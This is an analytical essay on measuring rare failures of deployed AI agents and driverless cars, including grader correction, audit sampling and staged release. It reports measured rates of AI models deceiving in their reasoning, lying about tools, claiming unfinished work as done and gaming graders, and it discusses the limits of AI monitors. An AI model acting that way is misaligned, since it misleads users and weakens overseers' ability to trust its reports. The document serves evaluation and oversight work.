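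If the retailer knows both error rates, it can work backwards. Let $F$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate. The share of requests that the grader flags is

$$p = sF + f(1-F)$$

and solving for $F$ gives

$$F = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

With the exact flag rate of 0.5895%, this is $(0.5895 - 0.5)/(90 - 0.5)$, or 0.1%, the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for AI graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two error rates from a calibration set, a group of cases that people have labelled.

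The formula gives a good estimate only if the retailer knows $f$ very precisely. If it believes the false-positive rate is 0.45% when it is really 0.5%, the formula gives 0.156%, which is more than 50% above the true rate. The retailer has subtracted about 450 false alarms instead of 500, and it counts the extra 50 as real failures. If it believes the rate is 0.55%, the estimate falls to 0.044%, and at 0.6% it becomes negative. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less. If the retailer believes its grader catches 80% of failures instead of 90%, the estimate rises only to 0.113%.

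To measure a false-positive rate of 0.5% to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to check about 76,000 good decisions, and the corrected failure rate would still be uncertain by more than half in either direction. If they instead reviewed 76,000 random requests, they would find about 76 wrong payments and know the failure rate to within about 22%. When false alarms are more common than failures, as they are here, reviewing random requests is a better use of people's time than calibrating the grader.

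The correction works better for common events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a model that judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In the calibration set, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of the 94 others. With 3 errors in 94, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. That uncertainty may be tolerable when a large share of pairs are similar, but it would make the correction useless for rare events such as wrong refunds. If the model flags fewer pairs than the estimated false-positive rate alone would produce, the researchers set the corrected rate to zero. That zero means the method can't detect any similar pairs, though there may still be some.

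They calculated their confidence intervals by recomputing the result 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random set of papers and new values for the grader's two error rates. The intervals therefore allow for mistakes in the calibration and for clusters of similar pairs within one paper. This method would also suit the retailer, which could draw fraud incidents instead of papers.

According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the formula also becomes unstable when $s - f$ is small. If a grader flags 30% of failures and 20% of good decisions, the difference is 0.1, so the formula multiplies any error in the numerator by ten. If a grader flags nothing, like the ordering agent's gate, then $p = 0$ and the formula gives zero or less, however many failures there are.

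A company that reuses an old calibration for a new model also assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on both models. That is doubtful if the new model explains its decisions more persuasively, because the grader may then approve more of the bad ones.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged requests

The retailer can avoid the formula by using the grader only to guide human audits. In this method, called two-stage sampling, the grader screens every request, and then people audit a random sample of the requests it flagged and a smaller random sample of the rest.

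In a month with 3 million requests, the grader flags about 17,700. Suppose auditors check 1 in 10 of these, and 1 in 300 of the 2.98 million that it didn't flag, which makes about 11,700 audits in total. They can expect to find about 270 wrong payments among the flagged requests and one among the others. Each of the 270 stands for ten wrong payments and the single one stands for 300, so the estimate is

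$$270 \times 10 + 1 \times 300 = 3{,}000$$

or 0.1% of requests. These are the same sampling weights the retailer used when it checked lost-parcel claims more often than other requests. In general, if $\pi_i$ is the chance that auditors select request $i$, and $N$ is the number of requests, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{failures found}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

This estimate is unbiased because a wrong payment with a 1 in 300 chance of selection adds 300 to the total if auditors pick it and nothing if they don't, so on average it adds exactly one. The calculation doesn't use the grader's sensitivity or false-positive rate, so a poor grader makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The auditors do have to judge correctly, though, and choose at random within each group. If they skip long conversations, for example, the weights will be wrong.

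The estimate is most uncertain for the unflagged requests, where the auditors found only one failure. One observed failure is consistent with an expected count from almost zero to 5.6, so the grader may have missed up to about 1,700 wrong payments that month. Combining both groups gives a 95% interval of roughly 2,600 to 4,400 failures. If the auditors had put the same effort into an ordinary random sample, they would have found about 12 failures, and the interval would run from about 1,600 to 5,400.

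In more than a third of months, the auditors will find no wrong payments among the unflagged requests they check. By the rule of three, the grader could still have missed up to 900, and the retailer should report that limit with its estimate.

The 10,000 audits of unflagged requests almost always find nothing wrong, but without them the retailer would never learn which failures the grader misses. Suppose fraudsters find a wording that gets past both the agent and the grader. Losses would grow while the number of confirmed failures stayed the same, and only the audits of unflagged requests could reveal the problem. The retailer could find more failures with the same number of audits by having the grader score each request, then auditing more of those that scored just below the threshold for a flag.

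*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes another way to combine people and graders, called PPI++. People review a plain random sample, and the retailer then adjusts their result according to how typical the sample was:

$$\hat{F} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the failure rate that people found in the sample, and the two values of $p$ are the shares of all traffic and of the sample that the grader flagged. $\lambda$ controls the size of the adjustment. Suppose people find 14 failures in 10,000 requests, a rate of 0.14%, and the grader flagged 0.70% of that sample but only 0.59% of all requests, so the sample probably contained more than its share of failures. With the best $\lambda$ for this grader, about 0.15, the estimate falls to 0.12%. The adjustment improves precision only about as much as reviewing another 1,600 requests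 would, because so few of the flagged requests are actual failures. Two-stage sampling helps more with rare failures because it directs reviewers to the flagged requests.

### Failure rates that developers have published

In 2025 the American standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. It describes validated methods as still at an early stage and lists the right balance between automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question.

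OpenAI has nevertheless published several failure rates from real use. They appear in its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests. The American think tank AEI summarised a similar report on GPT-5, and the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand described how OpenAI monitors its own coding agents.

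| What counts as a failure | Published rate | Denominator | Grader | Validation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A major factual error | 4.8% for GPT-5-thinking, 22.0% for the older model o3 | ChatGPT responses with web browsing | Not named on the chart | None on the chart | OpenAI |
| Deceptive reasoning | 2.1% for GPT-5-thinking, 4.8% for o3 | Responses | A monitor that reads the model's reasoning | 81% of flags correct, 84% of cases caught | AEI |
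| A reply below OpenAI's standard in a mental health conversation | 65% to 80% lower than before an update | Replies in sensitive conversations | OpenAI's estimate, using its written guidelines | Clinicians rating replies agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time | OpenAI |
| Output that may break the harassment policy | 0.056% for GPT-5.5 | Turns in recorded conversations | Automatic labels | Comparison with live data, which revealed bias | OpenAI |
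| Misbehaviour of severity 3 out of 4 by a coding agent | 0.01% for GPT-5.5 | Final turns in recorded internal work | An AI monitor | 97.6% caught in 21 clear cases, 69% in 63 borderline ones | OpenAI |
| A moderate-severity alert about a coding agent | About 1,000 alerts in five months | Tens of millions of internal coding runs | An AI monitor | It caught every case that employees reported | SecurityBrief New Zealand |

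The two GPT-5.5 rates are predictions from deployment simulation, in which the new model answers recorded conversations. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. The harassment figure does not account for the other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expects the rate in real use to be lower.

None of these rates should pass for a true failure rate without correction, but some comparisons between models are sturdier. If a grader makes the same errors on two models, its false alarms cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other:

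$$F_1 - F_2 = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{s - f}$$

Since $s - f$ can't exceed 1, the real gap is at least as large as the measured one. A false-positive rate of nearly 5% could account for all of GPT-5-thinking's major errors, but not for o3's rate being 17 percentage points higher.

The measured improvement between models also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. In conversations where users had reported factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it makes more claims per response.

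Correcting for false flags and missed cases barely changes the measured rate of deceptive reasoning. Multiplying 2.1% by 0.81, the share of flags that are correct, and dividing by 0.84, the share of cases caught, gives 2.0%. But the share of correct flags depends on how common the failure is. If OpenAI measured that share on o3's responses, the monitor's false-positive rate would be about 1%, and the corrected rate for GPT-5-thinking would be 1.4%.

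OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Potts and Sudhof cite a figure of 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025, of which 0.05% would be 1.3 million. These figures measure how often people bring up suicide, not how often ChatGPT handled it badly. OpenAI reports bad handling only as a relative reduction, and a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 40% of replies to 14%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

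OpenAI also used the same written guidelines to train the new model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned to satisfy the grader in ways that don't help users. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. This is evidence of a real improvement, though the comparison used especially difficult conversations and a different earlier model.

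The most detailed validation is for the monitoring of coding agents, and it shows how hard it is to confirm rare failures. Even a perfect score on 21 transcripts would leave a sensitivity of 87% plausible. If an earlier monitor helped to find those transcripts, the test excluded the cases that monitor missed. OpenAI also tried removing one category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions. Of the severity 3 cases, 95% were still rated at least 2, but fewer than half were rated 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they might never see a new kind of serious failure. False alarms could also account for every flag, since at a measured rate of 0.01%, this would take only one false alarm per 10,000 turns.

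AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* also covers the earlier system. For that system, 1,000 alerts in at least 20 million runs would be at most one alert per 20,000 runs. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately trying to provoke misbehaviour, so the rate in ordinary work was lower. The monitor caught everything employees reported, which is reassuring, but employees report what they notice, so comparing the monitor with their reports can't measure how well it finds failures that nobody noticed.

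OpenAI has since added monitoring to all tool-using work that its GPT-6 Astra model does for outside users, which takes significant computation. It also says that Astra is harder to monitor than the previous model. If a monitor's sensitivity fell from 90% to 60% between two models, it would catch a third fewer real failures even if the new model failed just as often.

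## Carrying evidence over to new versions and wider release

A measured failure rate applies to one configuration, so whenever the retailer changes its refund agent, it has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. Suppose it replaces the model every 50 days and discards the earlier evidence each time. At 100,000 requests a day, each version handles 5 million requests. Even if a version never fails, the rule of three can only show that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1.7 million requests at 95% confidence, and that limit would be the same after ten years of service.

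This limit matters for rarer failures and smaller groups of requests, but not for the retailer's original target of 1 in 100,000, which needs only three clean days. A target of 1 in 10 million needs 300 clean days, which spans six versions. Gift-card refunds make up 1% of requests, or 50,000 per version, so even with no failures, they support a claim of only about 1 in 17,000.

### How long a version lasts

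OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 118 days after the date on the model's snapshot (a fixed copy of the model). Businesses that use a model through the vendor's API usually have longer. OpenAI promises them at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, though a preview model may get only about two weeks. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that lasted exactly a year.

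| Model | Snapshot date | Retirement | Days | Strongest claim from 100,000 clean requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT | 13 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 118 | 1 in 3.9 million |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet for developers | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 365 | 1 in 12 million |
| GPT-5 for developers | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 491 | 1 in 16 million |
| GPT-5.1 for developers | 13 November 2025 | 1 April 2027 (planned) | 504 | 1 in 17 million |

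The last column assumes that a business adopts the model on the first day and changes nothing else until the last day. The retailer also rewrites its instructions, refund policy and fraud filter, so a whole configuration may last less than 50 days. Vendors can also change a model without renaming it. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) describes an update that made the model's responses more natural and better structured. When OpenAI retired older models from ChatGPT, it automatically moved the custom assistants built on them to newer models, so the owners got a new configuration without doing anything.

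### Following the trend

Starting from nothing seems wasteful if each version is a repaired copy of the last. Reliability growth models try to use the whole history by fitting a curve to the failure rate as engineers find and fix faults. In the Musa-Okumoto model, which Bell Labs researchers applied to telephone switches, the rate after $t$ days is

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{\lambda_0}{1 + \lambda_0\,\theta\, t}$$

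where $\lambda_0$ is the starting rate and $\theta$ is the proportion by which each failure, once engineers have dealt with its cause, lowers the rate. Suppose the agent starts with ten wrong payments a day and each one leads to a repair that removes about 2% of the remaining rate. After 50 days it makes 0.9 wrong payments a day, and after 300 days 0.16. The improvement slows down because a more reliable agent gives its engineers fewer failures to learn from. On this curve, it would take almost 14 years to reach 1 failure per 10 million requests.

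Other curves can give different predictions. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) fits the Musa-Okumoto curve and two others, the Gompertz and the Weibull, to data from road tests of driverless cars. The Gompertz and Weibull curves level off at a finite total number of failures, as if the software had a fixed number of faults. The Musa-Okumoto curve rises without limit, but more and more slowly. Two curves can fit the same two years of data about equally well and still give very different predictions for the tenth year. The paper also fits a flexible curve with no fixed formula, because learned systems may not improve in any of these regular patterns.

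An accurate curve still wouldn't show that the current version is safe. Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's test data and found them useful for planning further tests, but they point out that a falling trend doesn't mean every update was an improvement. If the latest update made the car worse, the curve won't reflect this until failures start to arrive sooner than predicted. Forecasts are therefore least trustworthy just after an update, when they matter most for safety.

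### What the California record shows

In their reanalysis of 479 California disengagements, when test cars left autonomous mode, Pan and colleagues also tested whether each company's rate fell over the two years. For each company they assumed

$$\text{expected disengagements in month } t = \text{miles in month } t \times e^{\alpha + \beta t}$$

The slope $\beta$ is roughly the proportional change in the rate per mile each month. For Waymo it was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month, or 40% over the two years. If disengagements are independent, the standard error of that slope is 0.011. The 95% interval then barely reaches zero, so Waymo appears to be improving.

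But the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what independent events would produce. Clusters of wrong refunds also cause this kind of overdispersion. Correcting for it multiplies the standard error by the square root of 2.03, raising it to 0.016. The interval then runs from a fall of 5% a month to a rise of 1%, which over two years is a range from a 70% fall to a rise of nearly 30%.

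| Company | Variance compared with independent events | Change in rate per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 times | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 1.09 times | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 2.99 times | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 1.12 times | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI still show clear improvement after the correction. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring rather than reported progress. That seems fair, but the result isn't evidence that Waymo's cars had stopped improving. The extra variation may come from something ordinary, such as a change in routes or vehicles, which monthly company-wide totals can't show.

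Even a clear fall in disengagements would be weak evidence of safety, because each one depends on the human driver as well as the car. Zhao and colleagues explain that drivers sometimes take over when nothing is wrong, because they don't trust the car in unfamiliar traffic or the ride is uncomfortable. At other times the car does something dangerous, neither the car nor the driver detects it, and luck prevents a crash. As the car improves, drivers also pay less attention and become slower to believe that they need to intervene.

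Suppose a car gets into ten dangerous situations per 100,000 miles and its driver takes over in nine of them. A year later it gets into eight, but the driver has come to trust it and takes over in only five. Disengagements have fallen by 44%, but unhandled dangerous situations have risen from one to three. A company that wants to publish a low disengagement rate also has a reason to discourage its drivers from taking over. The retailer would face the same problem if it judged its agent by how often clerks overrule it, since clerks who approve hundreds of good decisions a day may stop reading them.

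### Noticing when a version gets worse

Instead of predicting the failure rate, the retailer can watch for signs that it has risen. If it compares the new version's failures with the old rate every morning, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, each day brings another chance of a false alarm. A retailer that tests often enough will eventually reject a version that is no worse than the old one.

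A sequential test allows for repeated looks. Suppose the old version made one wrong payment a day and the retailer wants to know whether the new one makes two. It calculates

$$L = 2^k e^{-m}$$

where $k$ is the number of failures so far and $m$ is the number expected at the old rate. $L$ measures how much better a doubled rate explains the record than an unchanged one does. Each failure doubles it, and each day multiplies it by 0.37. If the retailer raises an alarm only when $L$ reaches 20, an agent that is no worse than before has at most a 5% chance of ever setting it off, however long the test runs. If the rate really has doubled, the alarm comes after eight to ten days on average, by which time the agent has made 16 to 19 wrong payments. If the rate is ten times as high, five or six wrong payments are enough.

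This test works well for a change that happens on the day of release. If the agent runs well for 50 days and then gets worse, $L$ will have fallen so low that the alarm would come more than a month late. A common remedy is to reset $L$ to 1 whenever it drops below 1, as the CUSUM method in factory quality control does. False alarms will then happen eventually, so the retailer needs a higher threshold. With daily checks and a threshold of 1,000, false alarms come at least 1,000 days apart on average, and the retailer notices a doubling in two to three weeks. Pan and colleagues say the choice of test should depend on how much harm false alarms and late alarms do. The retailer could accept a slow test for $40 refunds, but it would want a faster one for an agent that can delete records.

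Some changes show up sooner in a model's ordinary answers than in its failures. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) send a model the same prompt many times and record how often it gives each answer. They compare two sets of answers by adding up the size of the difference in each answer's share and halving the total. If an agent used to pay 70% of a fixed set of claims, refuse 25% and pass on 5%, and now pays 78%, refuses 18% and passes on 4%, the distance is 8%. A check like this could reveal within hours that a vendor had altered a model without renaming it. It doesn't show whether the new behaviour is better, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino acknowledge that rare responses may never appear in the sample.

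### Starting from a partial belief

Engineers usually know something about a system before they release it, because they have tested it and may have built a simple safeguard around it that they can check thoroughly. In Bayesian statistics, they would express this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then update it with the operating record. But nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate. When the record contains few failures or none, the result may depend mostly on details of the prior that someone chose for mathematical convenience.

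Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. Zhao and colleagues apply it to deaths caused by driverless cars, using the RAND study's figure for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The assessor first states a partial belief, which in the main example is 90% confidence that the car meets an engineering goal of one hundredth of the human death rate. The assessor also sets a floor on the car's death rate, here one death per million billion miles, because tyres and engines can fail however good the software is.

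The next step is to find the least favourable prior, which is the prior consistent with this belief that gives the lowest final confidence. The assessor has not said where the other 10% of the probability lies. A clean record would soon rule out very dangerous cars, so in the worst case the 10% lies just above the human rate, where a bad car is most likely to pass for a good one. The 90% lies exactly at the goal, the highest rate consistent with the belief. The prior therefore includes only two possible cars, one a hundred times safer than human drivers and one very slightly more dangerous.

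The assessor then updates the probabilities with $n$ miles and no deaths:

$$P(\text{good car}) = \frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Here $\theta$ is the prior confidence of 0.9, $\varepsilon$ is the goal and $p$ is the human rate. The good car would have a 99% chance of a clean record over 69 million miles, and the bad one would have a 47% chance. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities gives 0.893 and 0.047, so the probability that the car is good is 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047), or 95%.

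RAND's formula requires 275 million miles for the same claim, four times as many as the Bayesian calculation. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because only the Bayesian 95% is a probability that this car meets the goal, given what the assessor believed beforehand. The assessor already had most of that confidence before any miles were driven. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence that the car meets the goal, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. Starting at 50%, it is 273 million, close to RAND's figure.

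The saving therefore depends on the evidence for the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from an independent safety system, such as one that brings the car to a stop, if the system is simple enough to verify by conventional methods. An assessor would also need to know how often systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Being 90% sure of a hundredfold improvement is ambitious, and Waymo's published reduction in serious-injury crashes is much smaller than that.

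The method also becomes very severe after one death, requiring about 1.6 billion miles for the same 90% belief, compared with 435 million under the classical formula. The least favourable prior now puts the good car at the floor, where it would almost never kill anyone, so a single death counts heavily against it. Raising the floor to one death per trillion miles would cut the requirement to about 920 million, so the answer depends substantially on a number that nobody can measure well. Conservative inference is most useful for systems with clean records, so it is less useful for Waymo's cars, which have already been in fatal crashes.

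In the favourable case, where the retailer is already 90% sure that the agent beats a target of 1 in 10 million by a factor of a hundred, it would need 7.5 million clean requests instead of 30 million. Collecting them would take 75 days, which is still longer than a version lasts, and it's hard to see what would justify such confidence in a language model's judgement of customers' stories.

### Is the new version at least as good?

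If the retailer could be certain that each version was no worse than the last, it could add their clean records together. Zhao and colleagues confirm this for cars. If an old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and the new one is certain to be no more dangerous, the safety claim supported by those miles also applies to the new version before it has driven at all.

Even slight doubt that the new version is as safe as the old one greatly increases the driving required. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the car has to drive about 19 million miles without a death to support the same claim. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it has to drive 170 million. A car assessed from scratch would need only 69 million, because that assessor starts out 90% sure that the car meets the safety goal. The assessor of the new version has no direct belief about the goal,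 only a weaker belief that the new version is as safe as the old one. An assessor who can separately justify the 90% belief for the new version should use it.

An extremely long clean record for the old version can even increase the mileage that the new one needs. Such a record makes it more likely that the old car was nearly perfect, and in the worst case the new one is a step down from it. (The same mathematics applies to moving an unchanged car to another city, with "the roads there are no more dangerous" in place of "the new version is no worse".)

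The retailer could test this assumption by running both versions side by side and giving each half the requests. If they are equally good, at 1 wrong payment per 100,000 requests, they will make one wrong payment a day between them. The retailer would need about 52 wrong payments in total to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the new version's rate is less than twice the old one's. That would take about 52 days, two days longer than the new version will be in use. Ruling out a smaller increase in the rate, such as 20%, would take years.

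OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare the results before switching. This is worth doing because it will catch large changes, such as a model that no longer follows the refund policy, but a few thousand requests can't distinguish 1 wrong payment per 100,000 from 2. An engineer who says the new version is "no worse" is therefore usually relying on tests of common cases and a judgement about what changed. That judgement could reasonably be close to certain for a corrected typo, but even 99% confidence is hard to defend for a new model, since the whole decision process has changed. As the lost-parcel claims showed, an agent can get worse at one kind of request while its overall error rate falls.

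### Expanding in stages

Companies commonly release a system to a few users, see how it does and then let in more. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast such an expansion can safely go. They calculate the probability of getting through the next stretch of operation without a mishap, rather than trying to prove that the failure rate is below some limit. This claim is more modest, but it's the one a manager needs when deciding whether to start the next stage.

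The simplest version again starts from a partial belief, here the probability that the system has no dangerous design faults. If it has some, the worst case is a failure rate low enough for the faults to have stayed hidden so far but high enough for them to show up in the next stage. Operation without failures makes hidden faults less likely. The final confidence depends only on the prior belief and the ratio of future to past operation. The table shows the prior belief required.

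| Future operation, as a multiple of past clean operation | For 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 94% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

The clean record adds almost nothing in the bottom row, where the required belief is almost the same as the resulting confidence. It adds much more in the top row.

In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a developer testing cars on public roads is 80% confident that their accident rate is so low that it hardly matters during a short trial. The developer wants at least a 90% chance of completing each stage without an accident. According to the table, each stage can be up to three times as large as all the accident-free operation before it.

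| Month | Cars | Clean operation by the end of the month | Further operation this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 car-month | 3 car-months |
| 2 | 3 | 4 car-months | 12 car-months |
| 3 | 9 | 13 car-months | 39 car-months |

After the third month the developer keeps the fleet at nine cars. At that size the 39 car-months will last 4.3 months, and every clean month extends the period. The 10% risk applies to each stage separately, assuming that the earlier ones went well, so the chance of a mishap over the whole programme is higher than 10%. But it can't be much above 20%, because the developer started out 80% confident that the cars were practically free of the problem.

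Expanding too quickly uses up this allowance. In another of their examples, a company runs five vehicles at a closed site for two years without a mishap. It has a prior belief of 92% and wants 95% confidence, so the 120 vehicle-months of clean operation support another 600, or ten years for five vehicles. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, these will last only about ten months. It can keep the period above 15 months throughout by adding three a month for the first year.

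The retailer could plan a launch this way for a failure it hopes is impossible, such as showing one customer another customer's address. With the same 80% belief, it could allow the agent 1,000 requests on the first day, then 3,000, 12,000 and 48,000, and reach full traffic on the fifth day. But this schedule works only if somebody notices a failure on the day it happens. The courier's photo that exposed a false lost-parcel claim arrived twelve days after the payment. If the retailer had to wait twelve days after each of the four small stages, the waiting alone would take 48 of the version's 50 days.

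Bishop and colleagues also describe the limits of their method. It assumes that neither the system nor its use changes between stages, which suits trucks in a mine better than cars whose makers keep upgrading them. In the simplest version, a single mishap also removes all confidence, because it proves that the system wasn't free of faults. That is reasonable after a serious accident in the first weeks, but not for a large fleet, where even an acceptably safe design will eventually have accidents. When they wrote, nobody had combined these calculations with those for changing versions, but they thought it could be done if developers could show that their updates didn't reduce safety.

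### The public as test subjects

All of this tests a system's reliability on real people. Passengers in a driverless car have chosen to take part, but pedestrians crossing in front of it haven't, nor have honest customers whose refunds an agent refuses. Medical researchers would normally need the consent of people they involved in this way.

One reply is that society already does this with new drivers. The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* (2017) points out that teenagers get a licence after a very basic test, although everyone knows they will crash more often than experienced drivers. They lose it if their driving record turns out to be bad. No teenager could pass RAND's test either. The post argues that a developer should have to show that a car is unlikely to be much worse than human drivers, rather than prove that it's better. It proposes simulation and test tracks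 first, then public roads with safety drivers, and then a closely monitored release. The cars would go back to safety drivers if they had too many incidents.

The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out how far a software fault can spread. A reckless teenager endangers the people near one car, while a fault in a fleet's software is in every car at once, and a bad update can reach them all overnight. This is a good argument for releasing software in stages, because ten cars with a dangerous fault can do only limited harm before somebody notices. It also means that a company should stage every major update, not just the first version.

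Stopping rules limit the harm further, and the sequential test shows by how much. A system that fails twice as often as it should will have 16 to 19 failures on average before $L$ reaches 20, whatever the size of the fleet. If the failures are wrong refunds, they cost less than $800 in total. If they are deaths, about half of them would not have happened at the acceptable rate. Waiting for that many deaths would be indefensible, so a stopping rule for cars has to use more common, less serious events, such as minor crashes and near misses, even though these predict the number of deaths less reliably.

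The strongest argument for going ahead is that waiting also leads to deaths if the new system is safer than people. Waymo's injury record suggests that a long delay would have led to more injuries. But nobody could have known that when the first cars drove without a human driver, and Cruise could have made the same argument. The argument can justify a small first stage when there is good evidence from earlier tests, and larger stages as the record grows. It doesn't justify exposing people to a risk that a developer could have found with a safety driver or a simulator.

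Staged release answers the objection only if the company writes down the stopping rule before the stage begins, and someone without a stake in the launch can see the failures and enforce the rule. Otherwise, a manager who has promised full release by a set date will find reasons to dismiss the first few incidents. The company also has to be able to stop the release. The blog post notes that an operator can't suddenly disable a whole fleet without stranding its passengers, and suggests keeping the cars away from the roads or situations that cause the trouble. The retailer would normally switch its refund agent back to the previous version, but if the vendor has shut down the old model, the retailer will need enough clerks to take over.

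## Estimating rare failures before release

Even in a staged release, the first failures affect real customers. The retailer can estimate a failure rate before anyone uses the new agent in four main ways: replaying old requests, running the same requests many times, testing chosen scenarios and weighting the results, or extrapolating from near-failures. Each method is faster than waiting for data from real operation, but relies on an assumption that such data wouldn't require.

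### Replaying recorded traffic

OpenAI used deployment simulation to predict two of GPT-5.5's failure rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes the method. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and has the new model write the next reply.

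Graders, which are copies of GPT-5 with written instructions, check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or inventing a tool's results. The share of replies they flag is the forecast. After the release, the same graders check the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the share flagged with the forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data. It compared 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories across three releases, with the real rates. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which measures errors as ratios. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

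Across the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the published forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates. This is only slightly higher than the 0.87 from assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Both correlations are high because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, so anyone who knows which ones are common will get a high correlation.

Williams and colleagues had planned a stricter version of this comparison. They registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release and revised them afterward, but before anyone on the team had seen the real rates. The simulation beat the "no change" assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but on average it was no better (p = 0.66). Here are five of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

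| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Part of this difference is expected, since a forecast of no change must be wrong wherever there is a large change, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be. But the simulation also correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall for 84% of the large changes across the three releases. OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts that made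 earlier models misbehave. On the 13 large changes where both methods apply, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own recorded conversations, which ruled out changes in what users ask as a cause. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from differences between the test environment and the real service. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

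This is a serious problem for agents, because an unreleased refund agent must not make real payments. The retailer would have to give it a simulated payment tool, a simulated order database and so on. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 recorded coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, using another model to imitate the tools. They then showed a third model a real and a simulated ending to the same session. At first it mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitator could consult the original session, the code and a database of past tool responses, and could read from the network, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. (Some companies use shadow traffic instead. As *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes it, they copy live requests to the new model and record its outputs without showing them to users.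 This keeps the requests current but doesn't make it safe for the model to act on them.)

Replaying last month's lost-parcel claims lets the retailer grade many of the new agent's refund decisions at once, because couriers' photos have since settled many of those claims. But recorded customers can't respond to the new agent, so if it asks for a receipt and the old agent didn't, the record contains no answer. Simulating several turns of conversation didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts in early experiments, but that result may not hold for refunds, since fraudsters have more reason to change their story than ordinary chat users do.

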